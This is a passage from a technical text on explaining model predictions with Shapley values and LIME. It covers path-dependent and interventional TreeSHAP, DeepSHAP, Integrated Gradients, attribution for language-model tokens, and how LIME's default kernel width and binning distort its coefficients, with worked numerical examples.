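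Each feature $j$ tested on the way to a leaf gets two numbers. The first, $o_j$, is 1 if the input passes all the tests of $j$ on that path and 0 if it fails any. The second, $z_j$, is the share of training rows that take the path's branch at a test of $j$, multiplied over all such tests. A leaf with prediction $\nu$ then adds this amount to the worth of a coalition $S$:

$$\nu \prod_{j \in S} o_j \prod_{j \notin S} z_j$$

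The products cover only the features tested on the path. All others are dummies for this leaf, so we can ignore them. If the path tests $d$ different features, the leaf adds the following to the attribution of feature $i$:

$$\nu\,(o_i - z_i) \sum_{k=0}^{d-1} \frac{k!\,(d-k-1)!}{d!}\, e_k$$

Here $e_k$ is the sum of the products for all coalitions of $k$ other features on the path. It is also the coefficient of $t^k$ in the polynomial $\prod_{j \neq i}(z_j + o_j t)$, so we can compute it by multiplying out the polynomial one factor at a time instead of listing the coalitions. TreeSHAP does the equivalent on its way down the tree, multiplying in a factor for each new feature. At the leaf, it divides out each feature's factor in turn to get that feature's attribution.

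Each multiplication or division takes at most about $D$ steps, where $D$ is the depth of the tree, and a leaf needs at most $D$ divisions. The total for $T$ trees with $L$ leaves each is therefore $O(TLD^2)$, compared with $O(TLM2^M)$ for listing all coalitions of $M$ features. For 1,000 trees with 64 leaves, a depth of 6 and 20 features, that is about 2.3 million steps instead of 1.3 trillion, ignoring constant factors.

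The result has no sampling error. Lundberg and colleagues estimated that on their kidney-disease data (333 features and 10,745 patient visits), methods that use only the model's outputs would take almost two days of processor time to compute the attributions and more than three years to compute the interaction values. *QuadraSHAP* (2026) starts from the same products but writes the weighted sum as an integral and evaluates it numerically.

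### An attribution that depends on the tree's layout

The algorithm above is path-dependent TreeSHAP. To see what its value function measures, take a tree that computes $10x_1x_2$ and tests $x_1$ first. Of its 100 training rows, 40 are at (1, 1), 10 at (1, 0), 10 at (0, 1) and 40 at (0, 0). We want to explain why the tree predicts 10 at (1, 1), which is 6 above its average prediction.

| Known features | Path-dependent | Marginal | Conditional |
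| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| $x_1$ | 8 | 5 | 8 |
| $x_2$ | 5 | 5 | 8 |
| Both | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Attributions of $x_1$ and $x_2$ | 4.5 and 1.5 | 3 and 3 | 3 and 3 |

Only one leaf has a non-zero prediction. Half of the 100 rows follow the branch towards it at the first test, and 40 of those 50 do so at the second, so $z_1 = 0.5$ and $z_2 = 0.8$. The attribution of $x_1$ is $10 \times (1 - 0.5) \times (\tfrac12 \times 0.8 + \tfrac12 \times 1) = 4.5$, and that of $x_2$ is $10 \times (1 - 0.8) \times (\tfrac12 \times 0.5 + \tfrac12 \times 1) = 1.5$.

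The path-dependent column matches the conditional one when only $x_1$ is known, because the second test's proportions come only from rows with $x_1 = 1$ and so reflect the correlation. It matches the marginal one when only $x_2$ is known, because the first test's proportions come from all the rows. A tree that tests $x_2$ first makes the same predictions, but its attributions are 1.5 and 4.5. Both features are equally good first tests on these data, so the training software could choose between them arbitrarily, and that choice would determine which feature appears three times as important as the other. More rows in the same proportions would not change this.

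Liu, Steensgaard and colleagues (2024) prove in *Fast Estimation of Partial Dependence Functions using Trees* that whenever features are dependent, two trees with identical predictions can get different path-dependent attributions, and these need not approach the marginal values as the data grow. Filom, Miroshnikov and colleagues (2023) found, in *On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models*, two trees that compute the same function and fit the data almost equally well but have different top features over a non-negligible part of the data. They work at a US lender, and US law requires lenders to tell rejected applicants the main factors behind the decision. With path-dependent values, the stated reason could depend on how the software happened to arrange the tree.

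In a large ensemble, some of this may average out. If half of the trees tested $x_1$ first and half tested $x_2$ first, the averages would be 3 and 3. But training tends to put the most predictive features near the top of many trees, so we can't rely on this averaging.

### Interventional TreeSHAP

The second variant, interventional TreeSHAP, calculates marginal values exactly for a given set of reference rows. It compares the input with one reference row at a time. At each split, if both would take the same branch, the algorithm follows it. If they would take different branches, the algorithm follows the input's branch when the split's feature is known and the reference row's branch when it is missing.

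Suppose that reaching a leaf with prediction $\nu$ requires $a$ features to be known and $b$ others to be missing. Each of the first group then gets $\nu\,(a-1)!\,b!/(a+b)!$ from that leaf, and each of the second group gets $-\nu\,a!\,(b-1)!/(a+b)!$. In the example, this gives:

| Reference row | Number of rows | $x_1$ | $x_2$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (1, 1) | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 0) | 10 | 0 | 10 |
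| (0, 1) | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| (0, 0) | 40 | 5 | 5 |
| Weighted average | | 3 | 3 |

The layout of the tree no longer affects the attributions, because they depend only on its predictions. The running time is $O(TRL)$, where $R$ is the number of reference rows. With 100 rows, the ensemble of 1,000 trees takes about 6.4 million steps per prediction, nearly three times as many as the path-dependent variant.

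This method compares 100 million pairs to explain 10,000 predictions against 10,000 reference rows. FastPD, the algorithm of Liu and colleagues, first passes all the reference rows through each tree and stores the proportions, then looks them up for each prediction. The amount of computation grows with the sum of the two numbers, 20,000, but also exponentially with the number of features in a tree, so FastPD suits moderately deep trees. It also calculates the worth of every coalition, which lets users separate main effects from interactions.

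Filom and colleagues describe a faster method for CatBoost, a library whose trees use the same split at every node of a level. Such a tree's marginal attributions are the same for all inputs that reach the same leaf, so they can be calculated with the whole training set as the reference and stored in a lookup table.

### What the software does by default

Since version 0.47, released in March 2025, the SHAP package's tree explainer has automatically used the interventional variant if the user supplies reference data and the path-dependent variant otherwise. Many short code examples pass only the model, so they produce path-dependent values. According to Liu and colleagues, the widely used boosted-tree libraries XGBoost and LightGBM use the path-dependent variant in their own implementations. It is also the default in shapiq.

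The package's documentation recommends 100 to 1,000 random reference rows, but Liu and colleagues report that its interventional estimates use at most 100. An analyst who supplied 1,000 could therefore get less precise attributions than expected. According to SHAP's *Release notes* (2026), version 0.52.0, released in May 2026, logs a message when it takes a subsample, but at the "info" level, which Python hides by default. By default, the package explains the model's raw output, which is in log-odds for a two-class XGBoost classifier.

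To find out what the model does with its inputs, it is sensible to supply reference data, request the interventional variant explicitly, and check how many of its rows the software used.

### Neural networks

DeepSHAP is based on DeepLIFT, which compares a network's activity on the input with its activity on a reference input. It works backwards from the output:

1. Run the network on both inputs and record the activation of every unit.
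2. Start at the output with a multiplier of 1.
3. To pass back through a weighted sum, multiply by the weight.
4. To pass back through a non-linear unit, multiply by the change in its output between the two runs divided by the change in its input.
5. Add up the multipliers from all the routes that lead back to a feature, and multiply the total by the difference between the feature's two values.

DeepSHAP repeats this for each reference input and averages the results. The attributions satisfy completeness, and the amount of computation is roughly proportional to the size of the network times the number of references. But the ratio in step 4 replaces a curve with a straight line between the two runs, so the attributions only approximate Shapley values.

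The loan-default model with a recent job loss and missed payments is, in effect, a network with a single non-linear unit. Job loss adds 2 to the log-odds and missed payments add 4, raising them from −4 to 2 and the probability by 0.863. The probability therefore rises by an average of 0.863/6 ≈ 0.144 per unit of log-odds. Multiplying each fact's log-odds contribution by this ratio gives 0.288 for job loss and 0.575 for missed payments, whereas the exact Shapley values are 0.241 and 0.622. Lundberg and colleagues use the same kind of approximation to explain transformed outputs of trees, so the tree explainer's attributions for probabilities aren't exact either.

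DeepSHAP can make larger errors when a network has several layers. The network $x_1 - \max(0,\, x_1 - x_2)$ computes the smaller of its two inputs. Its output rises from 0 at the reference (0, 0) to 1 at (2, 1). The multipliers for $x_1$ along its two routes are 1 and −1, which cancel, so DeepSHAP assigns 0 to $x_1$ and 1 to $x_2$. The exact Shapley values are ½ each, because the output stays at 0 unless both inputs change from their reference values.

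Integrated Gradients, proposed by Sundararajan, Taly and Yan in 2017, moves in a straight line from the reference $x'$ to the input $x$ and adds up the effect of each feature along the way:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\bigl(x' + \alpha(x - x')\bigr)\,d\alpha$$

Integrated Gradients corresponds to the Aumann–Shapley value, an extension of the Shapley value to infinitely many players. We can picture each feature as cut into tiny pieces, with the pieces of all the features added at the same rate. For a single non-linear unit, Integrated Gradients gives exactly the same attributions as DeepSHAP with one reference. For the smaller-of-two network it also gives 0 and 1, because $x_2$ is the smaller value all along the line and small changes in $x_1$ have no effect. These attributions describe reasonably well how the output responds to gradual changes,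 but they describe poorly what happens when a whole feature is missing. The method needs gradients, so it doesn't work for trees, whose output is constant except where it jumps.

In their survey of estimation algorithms, Chen and colleagues classify DeepSHAP as biased but useful in practice. They describe a slower alternative, Deep Approximate Shapley Propagation, which reduces the bias but needs up to about $n^2$ model evaluations for $n$ features. As of 2022, they knew of no method designed specifically to estimate conditional values for deep networks.

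### Learned explainers

FastSHAP moves most of the work to a training phase. It trains a second network, the explainer, to take an input and return all its attributions at once. Calculating exact Shapley values as training examples would be too expensive, so FastSHAP uses the regression behind KernelSHAP. It draws an input $x$ and a coalition $S$, with probabilities given by the Shapley kernel, and adjusts the explainer to minimise

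$$E\Bigl[\bigl(v_x(S) - v_x(\emptyset) - \textstyle\sum_{i \in S}\phi_i(x)\bigr)^2\Bigr]$$

An explainer that minimised this perfectly, subject to completeness, would return exact Shapley values. In practice, explainers make errors that differ from one training run to the next. The audit by Oliveira e Silva and colleagues also used trained networks to produce its attributions, which sometimes ranked the wrong feature first.

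If the attributions don't add up to the correct total, FastSHAP divides the difference equally among the features. For example, if five attributions add up to 0.7 instead of 0.8, each gets an extra 0.02. Chen and colleagues note that this correction never moves the attributions further from the exact values. But because the corrected attributions always add up to the correct total, completeness can't be used to test the explainer. A learned explainer makes sense for a bank that explains thousands of decisions a day from one fixed model, but less so if the model changes every week, because each new version needs a new explainer.

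### Which models allow exact values

Computing Shapley values for a linear model takes only one multiplication per feature. Models that add up small parts are also easy to explain, because we can explain each part separately. For example, each tree in an explainable boosting machine uses at most two features, so no part has more than four coalitions. TreeSHAP makes exact computation fast for trees with many features, but only for its own path-dependent value function and for marginal values. Exact conditional values require the true distribution of the features, which is almost never available.

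For neural networks in general, no polynomial-time method exists unless P = NP, which most computer scientists consider very unlikely. The reason fits in a few lines. Take any logical formula $F$ with $n$ yes-or-no variables, and build a network that outputs 1 if $F$ is true and an extra input $y$ is also 1, and 0 otherwise. Explain the input where everything is 1, with zeros as the reference. Adding $y$ to a coalition $S$ raises the output by $F(S)$, the truth value of the formula when exactly the variables in $S$ are 1. So

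$$\varphi_y = \sum_{S} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|)!}{(n+1)!}\,F(S)$$

Every weight is positive, so $\varphi_y$ is greater than zero exactly when some assignment makes $F$ true. Deciding whether one exists is the satisfiability problem, which is NP-complete, so even determining whether an attribution is zero is hard in the worst case. For a tree, this is easy because we only need to look for a leaf that predicts 1.

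Fast methods can exist for particular kinds of network even though the problem is hard in the worst case. Shallow ShapNets allow exact Shapley values because they have one hidden layer and each of its units has only a few inputs. Chen and colleagues note that these networks predict less accurately than other deep networks.

### Tokens as players

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. To explain its output with Shapley values, we treat the tokens as the players and choose a number to explain, such as the model's score for the answer "yes". To represent a missing token, we can delete it, replace it with a special mask symbol or leave a blank. Chen and colleagues regard such replacements as tractable substitutes for marginal or conditional values when each model call takes a lot of computation. But they can change the meaning of the remaining text. Deleting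 "not" from "the film was not good" leaves a normal sentence with the opposite meaning, while deleting "good" leaves a fragment.

Suppose a sentiment model scores the sentence 0 without "not" and "good", 0.8 with only "good", −0.2 with only "not" and −0.6 with both. The Shapley value of "good" is 0.2, and that of "not" is −0.8. The value for "good" is positive even though adding the word to "not" lowers the score from −0.2 to −0.6, because it is the sum of the word's effect on its own, 0.8, and half of the interaction between the two words, which is −1.2.

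The main obstacle is the amount of computation. At 40 coalitions per player, the number suggested earlier for KernelSHAP, a 500-token prompt requires 20,000 model calls. If every call contains 500 tokens, the model processes 10 million tokens to explain one output. Using larger players, such as sentences instead of tokens, reduces the computation most. Ten sentences form only 1,024 coalitions, few enough to calculate the Shapley values exactly, but we can no longer tell which words in a sentence mattered.

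L-Shapley and C-Shapley still treat each word as a player but consider only coalitions of nearby words. With two neighbours on each side, scoring a word takes at most 32 model evaluations, however long the text is. This works if words interact mainly with their neighbours, but it misses interactions between distant words, such as a condition in the first paragraph that changes the meaning of the last.

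A more flexible approach assumes that only a few groups of words interact, but lets those words be anywhere in the text. A text of 100 words has 4,950 pairs and about $10^{30}$ groups of all sizes, but most of these probably have no joint effect. If we can identify the groups that do, we can compute the Shapley values by dividing each group's effect (its Harsanyi dividend) equally among its members and adding up each word's shares. The film example has only three effects: 0.8 for "good", −0.2 for "not" and −1.2 for the pair.

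One way to look for important groups of interacting words is to fit decision trees to the model's outputs on a sample of masked texts, as the estimators of Witter and colleagues do with samples of coalitions. A tree can represent only interactions among words tested on the same path, so it tends to pick out a small number of groups. The correction step in those estimators matters because the sample may miss an important group.

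### Video frames and words

In *A Video Is Not Worth a Thousand Words*, Pollard and Wray (2025) applied Shapley values to models that answer multiple-choice questions about videos. The players were whole video frames and the words, numbers and punctuation marks in the question and answers. The researchers blacked out missing frames, replaced missing words with blanks and explained the model's score for the letter of the correct answer. They used sampling to estimate the values for six open models and 230 questions from four data sets. The models used between 10 and 180 frames.

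Pollard and Wray compared the video with the text by adding up the absolute attributions in each part of the input. For FrozenBiLM, a model from 2022, the video accounted for 9% of the total on first-person videos, the question for 33% and the answers for 58%. Video contributed less than an equal share in every model except VideoLLaMA3, which is the newest and takes the most frames. Individual frames also contributed less than individual pieces of text, especially in models that take many frames. Adding more wrong answer choices increased the video's contribution.

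The low per-frame figures are weaker evidence than they look. Neighbouring frames are often nearly identical, and Shapley values divide credit equally among players that can replace one another. If any one of 180 frames is enough to answer a question, each gets 1/180 of the credit, even if the model can't answer without the video.

The totals are less sensitive to this, but sampling noise can inflate them because positive and negative errors add up, rather than cancel, when absolute values are summed. Pollard and Wray scale the largest attribution to 1, so errors averaging 0.01 in size on 180 frames that contribute nothing would add 1.8 to the video's total, more than the most important word could add. This could account for part of VideoLLaMA3's higher share. A direct check would be to black out all the frames at once and see whether the model still chooses the same answer, which needs only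 one more run per question.

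## Explaining a prediction with LIME

Like KernelSHAP, LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) fits a linear model to the outputs for altered copies of an input. LIME differs in weighting each copy by how close it is to the input, and the user can change how quickly the weights fall with distance.

The procedure has six steps:

1. Represent the input as a list of switches that a person can understand, such as "this word is present". For the input itself, every switch is on.
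2. Turn switches off at random to create several thousand altered copies.
3. Run the model on each copy.
4. Give each copy a weight that is larger the closer it is to the input.
5. Select the $K$ switches that best account for the model's outputs.
6. Fit a linear model to the outputs using only those switches. Its coefficients are the attributions.

Ribeiro and colleagues write the objective as

$$\xi(x) = \underset{g \in G}{\arg\min}\ \mathcal{L}(f, g, \pi_x) + \Omega(g)$$

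Here $G$ is the set of surrogate models allowed, $\mathcal{L}$ measures how badly the surrogate $g$ imitates the model $f$ near $x$, and $\Omega$ is a penalty for complexity. For linear surrogates they use

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\bigl[f(z) - g(z')\bigr]^2, \qquad \pi_x(z) = \exp\!\left(-\frac{D(x,z)^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

where $z$ is an altered copy, $z'$ its switch settings and $D$ a distance. The weight $\pi_x$ is called an exponential kernel, and $\sigma$ is its width, or bandwidth. The penalty $\Omega$ is infinite if the surrogate uses more than $K$ switches. Trying every set of $K$ would take too long, so LIME selects them with a lasso regression and then refits the chosen ones by least squares. The LIME software package uses ridge regression for the final fit by default, which adds a small penalty on large coefficients.

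### Text, images and tables

Three later papers analyse the package's default settings: *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* (Mardaoui and Garreau, 2021), *What Does LIME Really See in Images?* (Garreau and Mardaoui, 2021) and *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020).

| | Text | Images | Tables |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A switch stands for | One distinct word | A patch of similar pixels | A column's value being in the same range as the input's |
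| Switching it off | Deletes every occurrence of the word | Gives the patch its own average colour | Draws a value from another range |
| Sampling | Every number of deletions is equally likely | Each patch is off with probability ½ | Each column takes one of four ranges at random |
| Distance | Cosine, between switch settings | Cosine, between switch settings | Euclidean, between switch settings |
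| Altered copies | 5,000 | 1,000 | 5,000 |

These representations limit what an explanation can express. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro". No patch is responsible for the label, so switching patches on and off can't explain it. Replacing a patch with its average colour also hardly changes it if it is already uniform, such as clear sky. Garreau and Mardaoui point out that such a patch can get a coefficient near zero even if the model relies on it.

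For tables, the package divides each numerical column into four ranges that hold equal numbers of reference rows, so an explanation is about "income between \$30,000 and \$45,000" rather than income in general. The package samples each column independently, which produces the same kind of impossible inputs as the marginal value function and also breaks the correlations among the altered columns. Users have to list the categorical columns, because the package treats all others as continuous and would divide an unlisted column of numerical postcodes into ranges.

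The package's kernel has $2\nu^2$ in place of $\sigma^2$. The default width $\nu$ is 0.25 for text and images (25 in the text code, which multiplies distances by 100). For tables with $d$ columns, published accounts disagree on the default. *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* gives $\sqrt{0.75d}$, while the earlier *Explaining the Explainer* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020) gives $0.75d$. The documentation in the package's *lime tabular* code gives $0.75\sqrt{d}$. With ten columns, these come to 2.7, 7.5 and 2.4.

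With its default settings, LIME is much less local than its name suggests. For tabular data, the default kernel width is $0.75\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the number of columns. A copy that differs from the input in a share $t$ of its columns then has weight $\exp(-t/1.125)$, however many columns there are. Even a copy that differs in every column has a weight of 0.41, compared with 1 for a copy whose values all fall in the same ranges as the input's. For an image with 60 patches, almost none of the copies look much like the original. About 95% of them have between 22 and 38 patches turned off, and their weights run from 0.72 down to 0.29.

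### A worked case

We return to the model $f = x_1x_2 + x_3$ at (1, 1, 1), with zeros for missing features. We give all eight on–off patterns equal weight and keep all three features. A feature's coefficient is then the average output with the feature on minus the average with it off. This is $1 - \tfrac12 = \tfrac12$ for both $x_1$ and $x_2$, and $\tfrac54 - \tfrac14 = 1$ for $x_3$. The average output over all patterns is $\tfrac34$, so the intercept is $\tfrac34 - \tfrac12(\tfrac12 + \tfrac12 + 1) = -\tfrac14$.

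| Features on | Model | Surrogate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0 | −0.25 |
| $x_1$ only, or $x_2$ only | 0 | 0.25 |
| $x_3$ only | 1 | 0.75 |
| $x_1$ and $x_2$ | 1 | 0.75 |
| $x_3$ and one other | 1 | 1.25 |
| All | 2 | 1.75 |

The surrogate gives 1.75 for the input being explained, but the model gives 2, so the explanation does not satisfy local accuracy. LIME fits this input only approximately, as it does the other points, whereas KernelSHAP forces an exact fit at the empty and full coalitions.

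The three coefficients happen to equal the Shapley values here and add up to 2, the full change in the output. This is special to pairwise interactions with equal weights. For $f = x_1x_2x_3$, the same calculation gives each feature ¼. The coefficients then add up to ¾, but the output rises from 0 to 1, so the explanation omits a quarter of the change.

Ribeiro and colleagues suggest measuring how well the surrogate fits the altered copies and showing the result to the user. In the first example, the surrogate accounts for 86% of the variance in the model's outputs. A poor fit is a reason to distrust the coefficients, but even a good fit shows only that the surrogate approximates the model on texts with missing words or images with blanked-out patches.

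### The original evidence

Ribeiro and colleagues tested whether LIME finds the features a model uses by applying it to models whose important features they already knew. They trained sparse logistic regressions and decision trees to classify book and DVD reviews as positive or negative, using at most ten words from any review. LIME, also limited to ten words, recovered on average more than 90% of the important words for both types of model. A greedy method that removed one word at a time did much worse on the trees, because removing a single word often left the prediction unchanged, as in the OR example.

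This is good evidence that LIME can find the words that simple models rely on. But recall doesn't measure whether the coefficients have the right size or sign, and it doesn't penalise irrelevant words that fill the remaining places on the list. Sparse logistic regression is also an easy case because it is close to the kind of model that LIME fits.

"Why Should I Trust You?" describes another simulation, in which a quarter of the words were labeled untrustworthy and simulated users judged whether a prediction would change without them. Users who relied on LIME's surrogate judged this better than users of three rival methods, for all the classifiers tested. The simulated users knew exactly which words to distrust, which real users rarely do.

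The best-known case is a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy on held-out data. LIME's explanation of one prediction listed "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which come from message headers and have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. Removing the headers didn't solve the problem, because the classifier then relied on the names of frequent posters.

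Ribeiro and colleagues checked the diagnosis on web pages about the two subjects, 819 for each. The classifier's accuracy on these pages was 57.3%, not far above guessing. A version trained without many of the misleading words reached 69.0%, though it had scored only 88.6% on the newsgroup data. This check doesn't depend on LIME, so it strongly supports the claim that the classifier had learned the wrong things. Counting the words most associated with each class would also have revealed "Posting", but it wouldn't have shown that the classifier used the word for a given post.

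Nobody can read an explanation for every post, so Ribeiro and colleagues added SP-LIME, a procedure for choosing which explanations to show. It scores each word by the square root of the sum of its absolute coefficients over all the explanations. It then repeatedly picks the post whose explanation adds the highest total score from words not yet covered. This greedy method guarantees at least 63% of the best possible coverage.

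"Why Should I Trust You?" tested SP-LIME on pairs of random forests with almost identical validation accuracy but test accuracies at least five percentage points apart. The difference came from ten artificial words that were informative only in the training and validation data. A simulated user who distrusted every artificial word that appeared in the explanations identified the better forest most reliably with SP-LIME. Experiments with human subjects gave similar results.

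### What LIME gives for a linear model

If LIME can't explain a linear model correctly, there is little reason to trust it on a neural network. Garreau and von Luxburg showed that with enough altered copies, the coefficients for tables settle at values that a formula can predict. For a linear model in which column $j$ has the coefficient $\lambda_j$, LIME's coefficient is

$$\beta_j = \lambda_j\,(m_{\text{in}} - m_{\text{out}})$$

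Here $m_{\text{in}}$ is the column's average sampled value within the input's range, and $m_{\text{out}}$ is the mean of its averages in the other ranges. LIME thus recovers $\lambda_j$ up to a factor that differs between columns and between inputs. A column that the model ignores gets zero, apart from sampling noise, even if the model is non-linear.

If a column is spread evenly between −10 and 10 and the model's coefficient for it is 1, the column's exact contribution is its value minus its mean. The mean is zero, so the contribution equals the value.

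| Value | Exact contribution | LIME, four ranges | LIME, five ranges |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −0.1 | −0.1 | −3.3 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 3.3 | 0 |
| 4.9 | 4.9 | 3.3 | 5 |
| 5.1 | 5.1 | 10 | 5 |

With four ranges, moving the value from −0.1 to 0.1 reverses the coefficient's sign, and moving it from 4.9 to 5.1 triples the coefficient. Moving it from 0.1 to 4.9 leaves the coefficient the same because both values lie in the same range. With five ranges, any value between −2 and 2 gets a coefficient of zero, however large $\lambda_j$ is, because the averages of the other ranges balance around the middle one. Garreau and von Luxburg showed this with a linear model of ten columns, where changing from four ranges to five brought all ten coefficients close to zero.

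Completeness therefore can't hold in general for tabular data. All inputs whose feature values fall in the same ranges get the same surrogate and so the same surrogate prediction, but the model's own predictions for them usually differ.

Their earlier analysis had found that the kernel width could also reduce a feature's coefficient to zero. For the model $10x_1 - 10x_2$, the coefficients were about 11.4 and −4.1 at a width of 1, but the second was zero at a width of 0.53. That analysis used a simplified LIME that weighted each altered copy by its actual distance from the input. In the package, the weights depend only on which columns have changed range, and the later paper shows that for linear models the width then has no effect on the coefficients.

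The formula leaves out the ridge penalty, which has almost no effect at ordinary kernel widths. But if the kernel is very narrow, the weights become so small that the penalty dominates and pushes all the coefficients towards zero.

For text, Mardaoui and Garreau studied linear models that represent a document by TF-IDF scores, which are high for words that are frequent in the document but rare elsewhere. LIME's coefficient for a word is approximately 1.36 times the model's coefficient times the word's score. The factor exceeds 1 because the vector of scores is rescaled to a fixed length, so deleting some words raises the scores of the others. For a linear model of images, LIME's coefficient for a patch is the sum over its pixels of the model's coefficient times the difference between the pixel and its replacement, which is exactly the patch's contribution to the model's output.

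### How the kernel width changes the answer

With non-linear models, the kernel width affects the size and sign of the coefficients. In the sickness score from Lundberg and Lee's user study, fever adds 5 if there is no cough and subtracts 3 if there is. If cough is present in a weighted share $q$ of the copies, the coefficient for fever is $5(1-q) - 3q = 5 - 8q$. A narrower kernel gives less weight to copies without cough, so $q$ rises. The table assumes that each symptom is present in half of the copies, and it ignores the ridge penalty.

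| Kernel width | Weight of a copy with one symptom missing | Coefficient of each symptom |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Very wide | 1 | +1 |
| 1.06 (default for two columns) | 0.64 | +0.1 |
| 0.5 | 0.14 | −2.0 |
| Very narrow | Near 0 | −3 |

The wide kernel gives the Shapley value, and the narrow one gives the effect of removing a single symptom from this patient. Both are accurate, but a user who sees only the default result would conclude that the symptoms hardly matter. A narrow kernel can also mislead, because it amounts to changing one feature at a time. For (1 OR 1), it would give both inputs a coefficient near zero.

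The same thing happens with real models. Garreau and von Luxburg found a feature in a wine-quality model whose coefficient changed sign with the width. In a text example from Mardaoui and Garreau, the word "came" had a negative coefficient at a width of about 0.1 and a positive one above 0.2. The default for text is 0.25, which they consider unsatisfactory, but they know of no principled way to choose a better width. For tabular data, Garreau and von Luxburg recommend large widths, where the coefficients stop changing, and find the tabular default acceptable. Large widths make the explanation more stable but lose most of its locality.

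### Combinations of features

LIME also gives less credit to features that act only in combination, and how much less depends on the type of data. Suppose a model outputs 1 if $q$ particular parts of the input are all present and 0 otherwise. The formulas in the three papers give each of these parts the following coefficients when the kernel is very wide and, for text, the document is long.

| Parts required | Shapley value | Text | Images | Tables, four ranges |
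| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.06 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.13 | 0.02 |

The Shapley column counts the output as 0 whenever a part is missing. The other columns differ because of the sampling. Four features in tabular data all stay in their original ranges in only one copy in 256, so the surrogate is fitted to few examples of the combination. If a decision tree requires four conditions, LIME's explanation could therefore make none of them seem important.

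For images, the explanation also depends on how the image is divided into patches. Garreau and Mardaoui built a detector that responds when all the pixels of a certain shape are lit. If the shape lies within one patch, LIME gives that patch a coefficient of 1. If the shape crosses into a second patch, each gets about ½, even when the second contains only a tiny part of the shape.

On tabular data, LIME can also give a column a large coefficient where the model is flat. Garreau and von Luxburg trained a tree on data with a single bump in a flat two-dimensional surface. The first column got a large coefficient even for inputs far from the bump, if they were in the same range as the bump in that column. If the bump fills one cell of the four-by-four grid, the column's coefficient at the default width is 0.34 for an input inside the cell and 0.22 for one anywhere else in the same range. Garreau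 and von Luxburg suggest a distance based on the actual values as a possible remedy, and expect the problem to be less visible with many columns.

Garreau and Mardaoui also found that LIME's attributions for images resemble Integrated Gradients attributions summed over each patch. For a simple network on small images, the two methods' top five patches were almost always the same. For three large networks, the overlap (shared patches divided by all patches on either top-five list) was 0.35 to 0.43, compared with about 0.05 by chance. An overlap of 0.35 means the lists share between two and three of their five patches. Integrated Gradients needed only 20 gradient calculations, compared with 1,000 model calls for LIME, but it doesn't work for tree models.

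### Different results from the same input

LIME generates its altered copies at random, so two runs on the same input can give different explanations. This variation comes from the part of the model that the surrogate fails to fit. If each switch is on in half of the copies and the surrogate's errors have a typical size $s$, the standard error of a coefficient is roughly $2s/\sqrt{N}$ for $N$ equally weighted copies. For $x_1x_2 + x_3$, $s$ is ¼, so the standard error is 0.05 with 100 copies and 0.007 with 5,000. Explanations of an additive model don't vary between runs once there are enough copies to determine the fit.

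Sampling variation affects small coefficients the most. Suppose an image surrogate has typical errors of 0.2, and two patches have true coefficients of 0.03 and 0.02. With 1,000 copies, the patches appear in the wrong order in about 29% of runs. This falls to 13% with 4,000 copies and about 1% with 16,000. Selecting only the top $K$ features makes the variation more visible, because a patch near the cut-off can disappear from the explanation.

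As with KernelSHAP, rerunning LIME with different random seeds shows how much the explanation varies. Garreau and von Luxburg usually ran LIME 100 times and plotted the spread of each coefficient. For a top-$K$ list, recording how often each feature appears across runs also helps. Fixing the seed makes the result repeatable but only hides the variation.

Theory is little help in choosing the number of copies. Garreau and Mardaoui's guarantee for images requires a number of copies that grows with the seventh power of the number of patches. With 60 patches and the default width, that is more than $10^{40}$ copies, even without the constants. In their experiments, the coefficients matched the predicted ones well with 1,000 copies, so the bound is far too high to use.

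For short texts and images with few patches, we can avoid randomness by evaluating every pattern of switches. Twelve switches have 4,096 patterns, fewer than the 5,000 copies that LIME draws for text by default. If there are too many switches, we can merge words into phrases or use larger patches, but the explanation will be less detailed. Pairing each pattern with its complement, as in KernelSHAP, removes the noise from pairwise interactions if both patterns have the same weight. LIME's kernel gives them different weights unless it is very wide, so pairing removes only part of this noise.

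Some variants of LIME replace the random copies with a fixed set of training rows near the input. Repeated runs then agree, but the explanation depends on which rows are available. None of these measures prevents attributions from jumping between similar inputs on either side of a range boundary, as in the linear example, where −3.3 became 3.3. To find these jumps, we have to explain slightly altered inputs as well as rerun LIME on the same one.

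### When to prefer LIME to SHAP

For tables, SHAP is usually the better choice. It uses the actual value of each column instead of a range, its attributions add up to the difference between the prediction and the average prediction, and it can be computed exactly for tree models. LIME's main advantage is that it needs fewer model calls, which matters if each call is slow or costs money. It takes 5,000 calls regardless of the number of reference rows, while KernelSHAP with 100 features and 100 reference rows takes about 400,000 at the setting suggested earlier. Users who choose LIME should vary the number of ranges and the kernel width before trusting an attribution's sign or an attribution of zero.

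The case for LIME is stronger with text and images. Neither method needs reference rows to delete words or blank out patches, so they differ little in computation, but LIME is designed to return a short list. Someone who wants to know whether a classifier relies on message headers needs only the five or ten most influential words. LIME did this well in the newsgroup case, and an incorrect coefficient for "Posting" would not have changed the diagnosis.

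LIME is a poor choice when the sizes of the attributions matter, for example when a bank has to account for the whole gap between an applicant's score and the average. The surrogate may not reproduce the applicant's score, and its coefficients can leave out much of the effect of features that interact.

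## Attribution and the learned parameters of a model

A model's learned parameters are fixed after training, but its attributions depend on the input. A linear model learns one coefficient for each feature, which we can calculate from the attributions. Most other models have no single parameter for each feature, so researchers have also computed attributions for parts of a network, such as its units or components of its weights.

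### Recovering coefficients from SHAP values

With the marginal value function, a feature's SHAP value in a linear model is its coefficient $w_i$ times its distance from the mean. Dividing by that distance returns the coefficient:

$$w_i = \frac{\varphi_i}{x_i - E[X_i]}$$

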